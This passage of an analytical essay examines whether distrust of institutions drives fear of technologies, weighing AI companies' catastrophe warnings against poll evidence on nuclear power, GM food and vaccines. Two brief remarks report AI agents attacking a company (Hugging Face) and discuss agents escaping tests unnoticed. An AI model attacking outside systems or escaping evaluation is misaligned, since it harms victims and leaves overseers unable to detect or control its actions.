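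Lovely also points out that some of the warnings predate the companies. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. This was nearly a year before OpenAI was formally founded, so he had no chatbot to advertise. But fear of AI could still help a founder recruit engineers and raise money for a laboratory that promised to be careful. A reader of The Obsolete Newsletter suggested that Altman had stressed the danger while it brought in support and played it down once caution became a disadvantage. Lovely largely agreed that this may have happened, though he guessed that Altman had believed the warning in 2015. By late 2023, Altman was telling interviewers that he did not expect extinction, and in 2026 he was calling for restraint again. His statements are therefore poor evidence for or against the danger.

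The best part of the reply is that some people who warn of catastrophe don't sell AI. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, stayed out of the big technology companies and warns of extinction. An employee who resigns over the danger, as the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon did in September 2026, gives up a stake in the business. Andrew Ng, also a prominent AI researcher, would not accept that outsiders are disinterested, and argues in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* that there are incentives for doomsaying. A dire prediction can bring a professor attention and research grants. But a scientist can also become well known by calling the fears silly, so the incentive to seek attention does not favor only those who give warnings.

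Stock movements on the day of the "hoax" posts were evidence against the claim about share prices. ABC News reported that stocks slipped that Monday morning because slower AI development could reduce demand for chips and building materials. But this evidence covers only one morning, and a warning might still raise the value of the company that issues it while lowering the value of its suppliers.

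Some of the evidence no longer depends on trusting anyone's motives. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked a separate company, Hugging Face. But the public still depends on AI companies for information about unreleased systems, because, as Axios notes, the companies work with new models weeks before anyone else sees them. This early access gives their staff something real to warn about, but outsiders can't check it.

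### How far should a suspect warning move anyone?

People may believe that AI companies would warn of catastrophe whether or not the danger was real, because fear helps sell their products. If so, a warning gives them no reason to change their estimate of the danger. The same reasoning applies to the company's assurance in the earlier example.

Believing the hype objection is therefore a reason to ignore the companies and look at other evidence. It is not a reason to become less afraid than before. For that, a person must think a warning is more likely when the danger is imaginary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that advanced AI is catastrophically dangerous, and expects the companies to warn 90% of the time if the danger is imaginary but only 60% if it is real. After a warning, the estimate falls to

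(0.20 × 0.60) ÷ (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.12 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 14%

There is some logic to dismissing an AI company's warnings about its own product. A company with a disappointing product has more need of hype, and one with a dangerous product has a reason to hide the danger. A commenter on Newport's post recalled that fossil fuel companies knew of grave risks in the 1970s and concealed them.

Trump asked on 14 September when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant this as a reason to doubt their warnings, but it is a better reason to believe them, since people seldom ask for rules that will ruin them unless they think something worse will happen otherwise. That argument depends on whom the rules would hurt, because licensing that a rich company can afford and an open-source rival cannot would be good for the rich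 company's business. Lovely notes that Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which he calls the first real American attempt at binding AI safety rules. Their opposition is evidence against the idea that they spread fear in order to be regulated, though it fits the suspicion that they prefer general warnings to specific obligations.

### Two opposite effects of distrust

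Distrust can increase fear by making people more likely to believe that companies will mishandle AI, and reduce it by making them less likely to believe what those companies say about extinction. The numbers in this table are invented. Each shows how many standard deviations a measure changes when the measure before it rises by one standard deviation.

| Belief | Effect of distrust on the belief | Effect of the belief on fear | Effect of distrust on fear |
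|---|---|---|---|
| Companies will mishandle AI | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.20 |
| The companies' warnings are true | −0.5 | +0.4 | −0.20 |
| Both together | | | 0 |

If nothing else links distrust to fear, the last figure is also the correlation between them. A pollster would find no relationship and might report that distrust does not matter, even though it raises fear through one path and lowers it by the same amount through the other. If distrust lowered belief in the warnings by only 0.2, the second path would shrink to −0.08 and the correlation would be 0.12.

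A survey can separate the two paths by asking people whether they believe the companies' warnings. Among people who believe them equally, the second path has no effect, so the +0.20 effect in the invented example would reappear.

Distrust may also make some people more worried and others less, so that the effects cancel out between people rather than within each person. If everyone who trusts AI companies rated the danger 5 out of 10, while half of the distrustful rated it 7 and the other half 3, both groups would average 5, but the ratings of the distrustful would be more spread out. Researchers could look for that wider spread in data they already have.

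Whether distrust leads people to dismiss warnings of catastrophe or to take them seriously may depend on the kind of distrust. Someone who thinks AI executives are honest but careless has good reason to believe the warnings and be frightened by them, while someone who thinks they are competent but dishonest may doubt the warnings and expect the technology to work well. A question about "trust" in general, such as Quinnipiac's, doesn't distinguish between these two people.

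Distrust probably reduces belief in the companies' promises too. In remarks that Willison (2026) reproduced in August, Amodei wrote that a cheerful marketing campaign would not win back the public, because most people consider the claim that AI will cure cancer deceptive. A person who doubts both the promised cures and the predicted disasters could be gloomy about AI without fearing extinction.

No study appears to have measured both paths in the same people. The overlap in Quinnipiac's poll means that most distrustful Americans are at least somewhat worried about human survival, so most of them do not dismiss the warnings outright. However, they might be more worried if they believed the companies.

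### Why some Americans rejected the 2023 statement

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of industry leaders signed it. Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed, then asked a new online sample to explain their answers. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the explanations of the 342 people who disagreed by the reasons they gave, with some explanations counted under more than one reason.

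| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed (%) |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0 |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4 |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6 |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8 |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8 |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0 |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9 |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6 |

The list does not include distrust of the people who signed. The last reason has its own row even though only two people gave it, so a complaint about self-interested executives would probably have appeared if even a handful had made it. People in the largest group mostly objected to the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics, or thought climate change was more urgent. These objections resemble the left's worry about distraction, but the people who raised them were mainly defending other causes and did not accuse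 anyone of bad faith.

The study is still a weak test of whether distrust leads to dismissal. Rethink Priorities did not report showing respondents the signatures, and respondents who didn't know the warning came from OpenAI could not have discounted it for that reason. Rethink Priorities also acknowledged that people may be unaware of their real reasons, so someone who dislikes technology executives might sincerely write that AI is not advanced enough. The answers also date from 2023, three years before a president called the danger a hoax. Experiments that change only the messenger would test this better.

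A few of the quoted answers do mention institutions, and in those answers distrust goes with more worry. One person disagreed with the statement but understood why others were concerned, because the "tech giants" had taken no responsibility for social media. A second considered governments that use AI on their own people a much bigger danger than a rogue machine. A third dismissed the idea of an AI takeover partly out of confidence in the companies, reasoning that if they could filter out illegal and sexual content, they could clearly control exactly what AI does.

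## Nuclear power: do trust and fear move together over time?

If people judge a danger by who is in charge of it, fear should rise when trust falls and ease when trust returns. Nuclear power is a good test of this because American pollsters have asked about trust in the federal government since 1958 and about nuclear power since the 1970s, through three famous accidents and a long decline in trust.

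### Yucca Mountain

In 1987 Congress named Yucca Mountain, Nevada, as the only candidate site for permanently storing the country's most radioactive waste. The Department of Energy would run the site. Most technical experts thought deep burial was safe, but most Nevadans wanted the state to stop the project.

James Flynn, William Burns, C. K. Mertz and Paul Slovic looked for the reason in *Trust as a determinant of opposition to a high-level radioactive waste repository* (1992). They used a telephone survey of Nevadans from autumn 1989 and a method that treats trust and perceived risk as hidden quantities that each affect several answers. They measured trust with three questions about the Department, such as whether it would promptly disclose problems. They measured perceived risk with six questions about the likelihood of accidents and a rating of the first image that came to mind when people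 heard "underground nuclear waste repository".

Flynn, Mertz and colleagues' *A Structural Model Analysis of Public Opposition to a High-Level Radioactive Waste Facility*, the 1991 report behind the article, found a coefficient of −0.82 from trust to perceived risk. A rise of one standard deviation in trust therefore went with a fall of 0.82 standard deviations in perceived risk. Trust had no significant direct effect on opposition, but it had an indirect effect through perceived risk. People who distrusted the Department thought the site more dangerous, and people who thought it dangerous opposed it, partly because they expected it to drive away tourists. Expecting new jobs and public revenue made no significant difference.

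Squaring 0.82 gives 67% of the variance, compared with the 10% that Sjöberg considers typical. Part of the gap comes from the method, which removes the noise in survey answers. If only 60% of the variation in each measure were real, as in the earlier example, an ordinary survey would find a correlation of about −0.49, or 24% of the variance. That is still large, perhaps because the questions concerned one agency and one site in the middle of a political fight. The estimate also uses only the 291 of 500 interviewees who answered every question. The researchers assumed that trust affects fear, but someone horrified by nuclear waste could equally have decided that an agency planning to bury it nearby did not deserve trust.

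Later surveys of Nevadans help a little with this problem. Slovic, Layman and Flynn (1991), in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Nuclear Waste*, report that the share who would vote against the repository rose from 69% to 80% between 1989 and March 1991. Trust in the Department and in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and waste sites, fell over the same period. No waste had arrived, so an accident at the site cannot explain the change. But in November 1989 the Department had admitted that it was dissatisfied with its own assessments of the site and would essentially start again.

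Nevadans' trust in the President rose strongly in those same months. In CBS/New York Times polls compiled in Bell's *Public Trust in Government* (2025) for Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who trusted Washington to do what is right always or most of the time also rose, from 35% in June 1989 to 47% in March 1991, just after the Gulf War. Opposition to the repository grew as trust in the agencies responsible for it fell, even though trust in government as a whole was rising. But state politicians were campaigning against the project, which could have increased both the distrust and the opposition.

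### Trust and values in the same survey

Nevada was an unusual place, and Flynn and colleagues did not include people's values in their model. *The Future of Nuclear Power* (Whitfield, Rosa and colleagues, 2009) used a national survey and included values. The more people trusted the nuclear industry and its regulators, the less risk they saw in nuclear power and the more they favored it. People with traditional values were also more supportive, while people with altruistic values were more opposed.

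Trust in environmental institutions did not predict attitudes to nuclear power, although it should have if a general habit of trusting or distrusting organisations explained the link. Viklund's European study, by contrast, had pointed to general trust as an explanation. The American data were from 1997 and already old when the article appeared, but Big Think considered them still relevant because opinion on nuclear power had been fairly stable.

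### Three accidents and what officials did afterwards

An accident can frighten people because of what it shows about the technology and because of what the response shows about the people in charge. The balance between the two differed across the three best-known nuclear accidents.

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Little radiation escaped, but the operator played the accident down at first, officials contradicted one another, and after two days the governor advised pregnant women and young children nearby to leave. Support for nuclear power "plummeted", according to the Washington Examiner's *Support for nuclear power surges amid electricity price hikes*. Because the accident did so little physical harm, the confusion probably explains a good part of the alarm, although a near miss is frightening even when officials handle it well.

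The Chernobyl explosion of April 1986 was far worse, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly until a Swedish power plant detected the fallout two days later. American opposition to new reactors grew again, even though American officials had neither caused the accident nor hidden it. The simpler explanation is that people had learned how much damage a reactor accident could do, though they may instead have concluded that nuclear officials everywhere are secretive.

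Three reactors at Fukushima in Japan melted down after the March 2011 tsunami. The operator, Tepco, took two months to acknowledge the meltdowns and later admitted that it had deliberately avoided the word "meltdown". A commission appointed by the Japanese parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the company, its regulators and the government. Opposition to nuclear power in Japan kept growing for months after the accident, as these failures came out. That timing suggests that the institutions' conduct added to the fear, but people were also hearing about contaminated food and soil during those months.

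Americans' trust in their own government did not follow the same course as their support for nuclear power:

| Accident | Trust in Washington before (%) | Trust in Washington after (%) | US support for nuclear power afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | 29 (December 1978) | 30 (November 1979) | Fell sharply |
| Chernobyl | 42 (January 1986) | 40 (September 1986) | Fell |
| Fukushima | 29 (February 2011) | 19 (August 2011) | Stayed ahead of opposition until 2015 |

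Support for nuclear power fell after the two accidents that did not change general trust, and it did not fall in the year when general trust dropped by ten points. Trust in the nuclear industry or the NRC may have fallen, but Bell's series does not measure it.

### Why Germany closed its reactors

After Fukushima, the German government shut the country's oldest reactors within days and passed a law that summer to close the rest by 2022. The last three closed in April 2023, after a short extension because of the war in Ukraine. France and Britain kept their nuclear programmes after the same accident.

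General distrust of government does not explain the difference between Germany and France well, since surveys have usually found Germans at least as trusting of their national government as the French. Officials' conduct does not explain it well either. After Chernobyl, German authorities confused the public by setting very different limits for radioactivity in milk, but the French radiation protection service gave misleadingly calm assurances, and France remained committed to nuclear power.

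Germany differed mainly in its politics. Protesters had occupied a planned reactor site at Wyhl in 1975, and the Green Party, which grew partly out of the anti-nuclear movement, had been in parliament since 1983. In 2002, a government that included the Greens passed a law to phase out nuclear power. Chancellor Angela Merkel's coalition extended the reactors' lives in late 2010, which was unpopular. The Fukushima disaster happened a few months later, two weeks before an important state election that the Greens won. Merkel in effect returned to the 2002 plan and sped it up.

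France got about three quarters of its electricity from reactors and had no comparable plan to fall back on. In Britain, the main parties supported new plants, partly to reduce carbon emissions. Italians voted overwhelmingly against a return to nuclear power in a referendum three months after Fukushima, as they had after Chernobyl. Fear seems to have changed policy most where politicians and campaigners had prepared an alternative. This fits cultural theory's emphasis on organised conflict, and it makes a country's policy a poor measure of how frightened its people are.

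### Support without trust in the 2020s

US data from the 2020s are hard to reconcile with the view that distrust drives fear. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) found that 59% of adults favored more nuclear plants, up from 43% in 2020. Bell's figures, however, show that trust fell in both parties.

| Share of each group (%) | 2020 | 2025 |
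|---|---|---|
| Democrats who favor more nuclear plants | 37 | 52 |
| Democrats who trust Washington | 18 | 15 |
| Republicans who favor more nuclear plants | 53 | 69 |
| Republicans who trust Washington | 36 | 20 |

The trust figures are from April 2020, when the pandemic had briefly raised them, and February 2025. Measured from August 2020, Democrats' trust rose by three points instead of falling, but that is still far too small a change to explain a 15-point increase in support.

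In more recent polls, support for nuclear power has kept rising while trust in government has kept falling. In March 2026, a record 46% of Americans wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power, according to Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026). That month, Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats wanted the government to encourage nuclear power, up from 42% and 32% in 2022. Jones (2026) reports in *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* that Gallup's measures of trust in the government's handling of domestic and international problems fell to record lows in October, as did trust in all three branches. A June Fox News poll, covered by The Daily Beast, found trust in the federal government at 25%, the lowest in that series.

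Democrats provide the clearest test, because their trust in Washington drops sharply when a Republican becomes president. It fell from 36% in April 2021 to 9% in September 2025. Yet between 2021 and 2026, the share of Democrats who wanted more emphasis on nuclear power rose by 10 points, to 42%. One shorter period does fit the distrust view. In Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.*, Republican support for nuclear energy rose by 12 points between 2023 and 2025, while Republicans' trust in Washington rose from 8% to 20%.

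Even a strong effect of trust could be hard to see in these trends. Suppose support for nuclear power is 40 points higher among people who trust the government than among people who don't. If the trusting share falls from 27% to 17%, as it did between April 2020 and February 2025, total support should drop by only 4 points (0.40 × 10). Something else could raise support by 20 points and produce the 16-point rise that Pew found. Distrust might therefore explain why some Americans fear nuclear power and others don't, but it cannot explain why support rose.

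### What changed people's minds?

Gallup links support for nuclear power to energy prices. Its polls found majority opposition only once, in 2016, when gasoline was cheap, and support began to recover as inflation rose after 2021. Bisconti Research (2026), a polling firm that specializes in nuclear energy, also finds that people who consider energy a serious national problem are more favorable to nuclear power. However, support kept rising between 2022 and 2025 even as the share of Americans who worried a great deal about the availability and cost of energy fell from 47% to 35%.

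Climate change better explains why some people support nuclear power. When Pew asked people who favor more nuclear plants for their main reason, 40% said nuclear power was clean or low-carbon. But support grew just as much among Republicans, many of whom have turned away from wind and solar power and now prioritize fossil fuels. They may like nuclear power for other reasons, such as its reliability or Trump's enthusiasm for it.

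Fading memory of accidents such as Chernobyl may also have helped raise support for nuclear power. Adults under 35 are about evenly divided on a nuclear plant in their area, while 59% of those aged 55 and over, who are old enough to remember Chernobyl, oppose one. But among Republicans, people under 30 are less supportive of expanding nuclear power than those over 65. Generations also replace each other too slowly to produce a 16-point rise in support in five years.

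A defender of the distrust view could answer that trust in Washington is the wrong measure, because Americans may have come to trust the NRC while losing faith in Congress and the President. This is plausible, since trust in the agencies and trust in the President moved in opposite directions at Yucca Mountain. But in 1991 Nevadans ranked the NRC among the institutions they trusted least, and the title of Kasperson's 2011 testimony to Congress, *Rebuilding Social Trust in the Management of Radioactive Waste*, implies that trust in those who handle the waste had not recovered. No recent national poll seems to have measured trust in the NRC, so a recovery is only a possibility.

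Support is also an imperfect measure of fear, because people can accept a danger for a benefit. Only 13% of supporters told Pew that safety was their main reason, while 44% of opponents named safety concerns. Much of the new support may therefore come from people who want the electricity more than they used to but are no less afraid of an accident. Asking about a plant nearby comes closer to measuring fear. In March 2026, 53% of Americans opposed one in their area and 45% were in favor, a gap of 8 points. Between 2001 and 2007, the gap was 13 to 29 points. Fear has probably declined somewhat since then, and restored trust in government cannot be the cause, because trust is lower now than it was then.

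### What carries over to AI

The nuclear case suggests that pollsters may learn little about fear of AI by asking about trust in "the government", and would learn more by asking about trust in whoever would approve or block a particular system. That is difficult in the United States, because AI has no dedicated regulator comparable to the NRC. Many people asked about regulating AI have only Congress, the President and the companies to judge.

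Americans could also come to support AI without trusting its makers or fearing it less, if they found it useful enough. But people who live near a power station can weigh its electricity against a local danger, while human extinction would leave no one to benefit from AI.

Nuclear accidents were hard to hide for long. Sweden detected Chernobyl's fallout with its own instruments, so the public did not have to rely on Soviet officials. When an AI agent escapes from a test, outsiders may have no way to learn of it unless the company or a victim notices and reports it. People's estimates of how often agents escape therefore depend more on trust in the company than their estimates of reactor accidents depended on trust in those running the reactors.

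A reactor or waste store also has a fixed location, so Nevadans could vote against one and German protesters could camp at one. The nearest equivalent for AI is the data center, and Gallup's *Energy* page reports that seven in ten Americans oppose one in their area, more than oppose a nuclear plant. Many of them may object because of electricity bills or noise. Blocking a data center in one county would not keep a dangerous model out of that county, since people can run the model from anywhere with an internet connection.

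## Genetically modified food: does distrust cause fear or follow from it?

Nevadans who distrusted the Department of Energy thought its waste site more dangerous, but no one could tell which opinion came first. Researchers have studied that question closely using genetically modified (GM) food, which comes from plants or animals whose DNA scientists have altered in a laboratory. Scientists broadly agree that GM food is safe to eat, but *Many publics around world doubt safety of genetically modified foods* (Pew Research Center, 2020) reports that across 20 countries and territories, a median of 48% called it unsafe and 13% called it safe. GM food has no record of injuring people who eat it, so trust, values and knowledge are more likely explanations for these answers than experience of harm.

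### Two models of the same correlation

Siegrist (2000), in *The Influence of Trust and Perceptions of Risks and Benefits*, tested a causal model in which trust in the institutions that use gene technology leads people to see less risk and more benefit in it, and those two judgements determine whether they accept it. In this model, a shopper who trusts the seed company would buy a GM tomato because that trust makes the tomato seem less dangerous and more useful.

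In 2002 the psychologists Richard Eiser, Susan Miles and Lynn Frewer, also studying food technologies, argued for a rival model. In their model, people start with an overall attitude to the technology, often little more than a feeling that it is good or bad, which shapes their answers to poll questions about risk, benefit and trust. A shopper who dislikes the idea of altered food will call it risky, see no use for it and think badly of any regulator that approves it. Distrust and fear then occur together, although neither causes the other.

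If the rival model is right, even a trusted regulator that approves a crop may calm nobody and only damage its own reputation.

### Comparing people with the same attitude

The two models predict different results when researchers compare only people who are equally willing to accept GM food. Under the causal model, the more trusting of them should still tend to see less risk. Under the rival model, trust and perceived risk should be unrelated within such a group, because the attitude that linked them no longer varies. Statisticians calculate what remains, the partial correlation, from the three ordinary correlations:

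(TR − TA × RA) ÷ √((1 − TA²) × (1 − RA²))

TR is the correlation between trust and perceived risk, TA between trust and acceptance, and RA between perceived risk and acceptance. Acceptance stands for the overall attitude. The numbers below are invented.

| What causes what | TR | TA | RA | Partial correlation of trust and risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust affects risk, which affects attitude | −0.50 | 0.35 | −0.70 | −0.38 |
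| Attitude affects both trust and risk | −0.49 | 0.70 | −0.70 | 0 |
| Trust affects attitude, which affects risk | −0.49 | 0.70 | −0.70 | 0 |

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in Risk Regulation*, used three sets of British survey data to test whether trust in regulation determines how acceptable people find GM food or is an expression of it. They concluded that trust is an expression of acceptability. People's general feeling about GM food accounted for much of the relationships among trust, perceived risk, perceived benefit and acceptance.

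Boecker and Nocella report in *A critical account of the relationship between institutional trust, risk perception* that consumer surveys in Italy and Germany also favoured the rival model. They also object to the causal model on logical grounds, arguing that trust can affect a decision only if the person already sees some risk, so a judgement of risk has to come before trust. That is a fair point about the first suspicion of danger, but trust could still affect whether a person who suspects a small risk sees it as trivial or serious.

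These surveys are evidence against the version of the causal model in which trust changes perceived risk first and the overall attitude afterwards. They do not rule out that trust shaped the attitude years earlier. In the invented example, that history produces exactly the same correlations as one in which the attitude came first, so more data from a single survey could not distinguish them.

Holding acceptance constant may also remove some of the variation in fear that trust was supposed to explain, because people who say that GM food is acceptable are partly saying that it is not very dangerous.

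Distrust and fear may also cause each other. Kelley (2014), in *Beware of feedback effects among trust, risk and public opinion*, warns about this in data on genetic modification, and Rousselière and Rousselière (2009) raise the possibility that people form their judgments of trust, risk and acceptance at the same time. For example, a parent who slightly distrusts a food company might avoid its GM products, read more criticism of them as a result, and end up distrusting the company much more.

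Interviewing the same people twice is one way to test whether distrust or fear comes first. If distrust comes first, people who distrusted regulators in the first interview should have become more afraid by the second than people who started out equally afraid but more trusting. Connor and Siegrist studied opinions of gene technology over two years from 2008 in *The stability of risk and benefit perceptions*, but they were testing whether those opinions last, not whether distrust precedes fear.

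*Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods* (2003) reports experiments in which trust did not influence how people reacted to information about GM food. Instead, people's attitudes to GM food appeared to determine how far they trusted the source and what they thought its motives were. This is the best evidence here for the rival model. But it concerns trust in whoever supplied a piece of information, and people may form their trust in a food ministry quite differently, over decades.

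### Europe after mad cow disease

The best support for the causal model, in which distrust causes fear, comes from Europe, where a failure by food regulators came just before the backlash against GM food. Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, spread through British cattle in the 1980s. British ministers insisted for years that beef was safe, then announced in March 1996 that BSE had probably caused a fatal brain disease in people. American GM soya and maize began arriving in Europe that autumn. Protests followed, supermarkets withdrew GM ingredients, and by 1999 European Union governments had in effect stopped approving new GM crops.

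Gaskell's *Agricultural Biotech And Public Attitudes In The EU* describes a 1999 survey of 16,082 people across the European Union. *Biotechnology and the European public* (2000) reports that opposition to GM food had grown, but Europeans still supported medical and environmental uses of biotechnology. It argues that people reject a risk when they see no real benefit or when they see a genuine moral problem. A general fear of altering genes would have turned people against the medical uses as well.

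Claire Marris, who had earlier tested cultural theory in Norwich, and Brian Wynne led a project called PABE that asked ordinary Europeans to explain their views at length. *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001) reports on 55 focus groups held in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain between September 1998 and October 1999. The researchers had chosen groups that differed as much as possible and were surprised to hear much the same arguments in all of them.

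Participants knew little about genetics and readily admitted it. They wanted to know why anyone needed GM food, who had decided to develop it, whether regulators could stand up to large companies, and who would answer for any harm. They judged these questions mostly by what they knew of institutions' past behaviour. "It's just like BSE!" was a typical remark, but they also brought up contaminated Coca-Cola, dioxins in animal feed and water pollution from pig farms in Brittany. They had concluded from each of these affairs that officials deny uncertainty, act only once the press or campaigners expose a scandal, and fail to enforce their own rules.

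They assumed that science could not foresee every effect of a new crop and did not ask for zero risk, but they distrusted officials who would not admit this uncertainty. They also found medicines more acceptable, partly because drugs come with a leaflet listing side effects and partly because they thought regulators tested drugs more strictly than food.

Marris and colleagues call it a myth that Europeans trusted food regulators until BSE destroyed that trust, as many policymakers believed, because participants described the handling of BSE as normal behaviour. But all the groups met after March 1996, and people who have lived through a scandal may forget that they once expected better. The comparison between countries is stronger evidence. British participants did not reason differently from those in the other four countries, even though BSE had hit Britain far harder.

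The order in which focus group participants formed their opinions supports the causal model. They distrusted food regulators before they had any opinion of GM food, so that distrust can't have started as a reaction to it. A supporter of the rival model can answer that focus groups record the reasons people give, which may not be their real ones. Someone who simply finds GM food unpleasant may have cited BSE because it was the obvious argument to offer a group of strangers.

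Both sides may be right about different kinds of trust. Years of scandals could make people wary of any new food technology, and that wariness could then determine whom they believe about a particular crop. This would fit both the focus groups and the experiment, though nobody has shown that it happened.

### Why the United States was different

American farmers have planted GM crops since the mid-1990s, and more than 90% of the country's soybeans were GM, according to Pew Research Center. France and Germany ban their cultivation. A common explanation for the difference is that Americans trusted their food regulators and had seen no scandal like BSE.

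Marris and colleagues doubt that Americans thought about GM food so differently from Europeans. They attribute much of the contrast in public debate to how the United States and Europe wrote their regulations. American polls partly support them. In the 2014 survey behind Pew Research Center's *Public Opinion About Food*, 57% of Americans said GM food was unsafe, although they had been eating it for nearly twenty years. As with nuclear reactors in Germany and France, policy did not reliably reflect how worried people were.

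Party politics may have mattered more than opinion. The same survey found no significant difference between Republicans and Democrats, or between liberals and conservatives, on whether GM food is safe, and no American party had much to gain from taking up the subject. The survey result is hard to reconcile with cultural theory, which predicts that egalitarians will distrust food grown from a large corporation's patented seeds, although political labels measure worldviews only roughly.

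Trust does not explain the differences among countries well either. Pew Research Center's *Science and Scientists Held in High Esteem Across Global Publics* (2020) covers both trust and GM food, using the same interviews. About six in ten Indians trusted scientists "a lot" to do what is right for their country, compared with about one in seven South Koreans. Yet 58% of Indians and 57% of South Koreans called GM food unsafe. Russia had the highest share, 70%, without anything like Britain's BSE epidemic. This is only a rough test, because trust in scientists is not the same as trust in regulators, and people in different countries may mean different things by "a lot".

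### Do opponents know too little?

The deficit model fits opinion on GM food better than the PABE groups would suggest. In the 2014 survey, 48% of Americans with more knowledge of science called GM food safe, compared with 26% of those with less. In the 2019–20 survey, among better-educated Dutch people, half of those who had taken at least three science courses called it safe, compared with 27% of those who had taken fewer.

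Strong opponents also tend to overrate what they know. In December 2017, a representative sample of 501 American adults rated their opposition to GM food and their understanding of it, then answered 15 true-or-false questions on science, five of them about genetics. The most extreme opponents scored lowest and rated their own understanding highest. The pattern held for the genetics questions alone and when the researchers controlled for education. In a 2005 European survey, stronger opponents also knew less about genetics in 20 of 25 countries.

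On average, then, the strongest opponents know the least. But the figures imply that quiz scores explained only about 4% of the variance in Americans' opposition, a correlation of about −0.2. In Bryson Gillette's survey on AI, the correlation between quiz scores and fear of extinction was the same size but positive, so the better informed were more afraid. Knowledge evidently does not change fear in the same direction for every technology.

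The quiz tested whether people knew that electrons are smaller than atoms. The focus group participants cared about whether food inspectors do their jobs, which the quiz did not cover, so an opponent of genetically modified food could fail it and still be right about the inspectors. However, in a follow-up survey, 73% of people with concerns gave food safety or health as their main reason, and understanding biology ought to help people judge those risks.

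Researchers have found little evidence that education changes attitudes to GM food much, and it has sometimes made people more hostile. Overconfidence may be part of the reason, because people who think they already understand a subject are less open to learning about it. These findings contradict the deficit model, which attributes opposition to ignorance and so predicts that teaching would reduce it.

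In the 2014 survey, people's views on whether scientists clearly understand the health effects of GM crops predicted their opinion of GM food better than their science knowledge did. Two-thirds of Americans said scientists do not clearly understand these effects, and most people with postgraduate degrees agreed. After allowing for education, knowledge and other characteristics, people who thought scientists did understand them were 24 percentage points more likely to call GM food safe, while people with more science knowledge were 17 points more likely. These results fit Sjöberg's view that doubts about science itself matter more than distrust of scientists, though such doubts are again hard to separate from fear.

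### Did American confidence fall from 37% to 27%?

In The Manila Times, Woods cites GM food as a technology that lost the public's confidence, saying the share of Americans who called it safe fell to 37% by 2014 and to 27% by 2020. Both percentages are correct, but they come from surveys that gave respondents different answers to choose from. The later American figures are from an article by the journalist Joan Conrow.

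| Americans' answers (%) | 2014 | 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|
| GM food is safe | 37 | 27 |
| GM food is unsafe | 57 | 38 |
| Don't know enough to say | – | 33 |
| Remainder | 6 | 2 |

Pew Research Center says the later survey let people answer that they did not know enough. In 2014 only 6% gave neither of the two main answers, so interviewers almost certainly did not offer that option. The share who called GM food unsafe fell by 19 points, nearly twice the drop in the share who called it safe. A columnist could have used the same two surveys to argue that Americans were becoming less afraid of GM food.

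Among people who gave an opinion, the share who called genetically modified food safe was 39% in 2014 (37 ÷ 94) and 42% in 2019–20 (27 ÷ 65). This doesn't prove that confidence held steady, because the 33% who said they didn't know enough might have leaned one way if pressed. But if just 10 of those 33 percentage points had gone to "safe", the apparent fall from 37% to 27% would have disappeared.

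Answers to another question do show growing worry. Courthouse News reported that the share of Americans who thought GM food was bad for health rose from 39% in 2016 to 49% in 2018. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults are wary of health effects* (2020) gives a later figure of 51% and describes opinion as steady since 2018. Among people with high science knowledge, the share barely changed between 2016 and 2018, from 37% to 38%. Woods could point to a real loss of confidence, but it was concentrated among people who knew less about science. That pattern fits the deficit model at least as well as it fits an explanation based on distrust.

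### Reading AI polls with this in mind

Pollsters usually ask about trust in AI companies in the middle of a survey about AI, so respondents who dislike AI may give the companies lower ratings for making it. To check, a pollster could ask a random half of the sample how much they trust Google and Microsoft before any mention of AI, and ask the other half after the AI questions. If trust was lower in the second half, and mainly among people who dislike AI, then attitudes to AI would be affecting trust.

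Controlling for people's overall opinion of AI would not show whether distrust causes fear or follows from it, because distrust could have helped form that opinion. Many Americans had years of experience with Facebook and Google before they heard of ChatGPT, much as Europeans knew their food ministries before they heard of GM soya. Researchers would need measures of trust from before people had a view on AI, and old surveys about social media companies may contain some.

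A "not sure" option already makes polls on the pace of AI development hard to compare. Most people have thought little about human extinction, so if a question about it offered "don't know enough to say", a third of respondents could easily choose that answer, as a third did when asked about GM food.

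## Vaccines and Covid-19: can distrust lower fear of a real danger?

Officials told the public that reactors and GM food were safe, and people who distrusted those officials tended to be more afraid. Health agencies, however, warn that a disease is dangerous and also recommend a vaccine and vouch for its safety. Someone who believes neither message will probably fear the vaccine more, and the disease less, than someone who trusts the agencies.

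Suppose, with invented numbers, that two people each start out thinking there is a 10% chance that a new disease is a serious threat to them and a 10% chance that the vaccine is. One of them believes that the agency judges such things correctly nine times out of ten. After the agency's warning, this person's estimate for the disease rises to

(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 50%

and after the agency approves the vaccine, the estimate for the vaccine falls to

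(0.10 × 0.10) ÷ (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 1%

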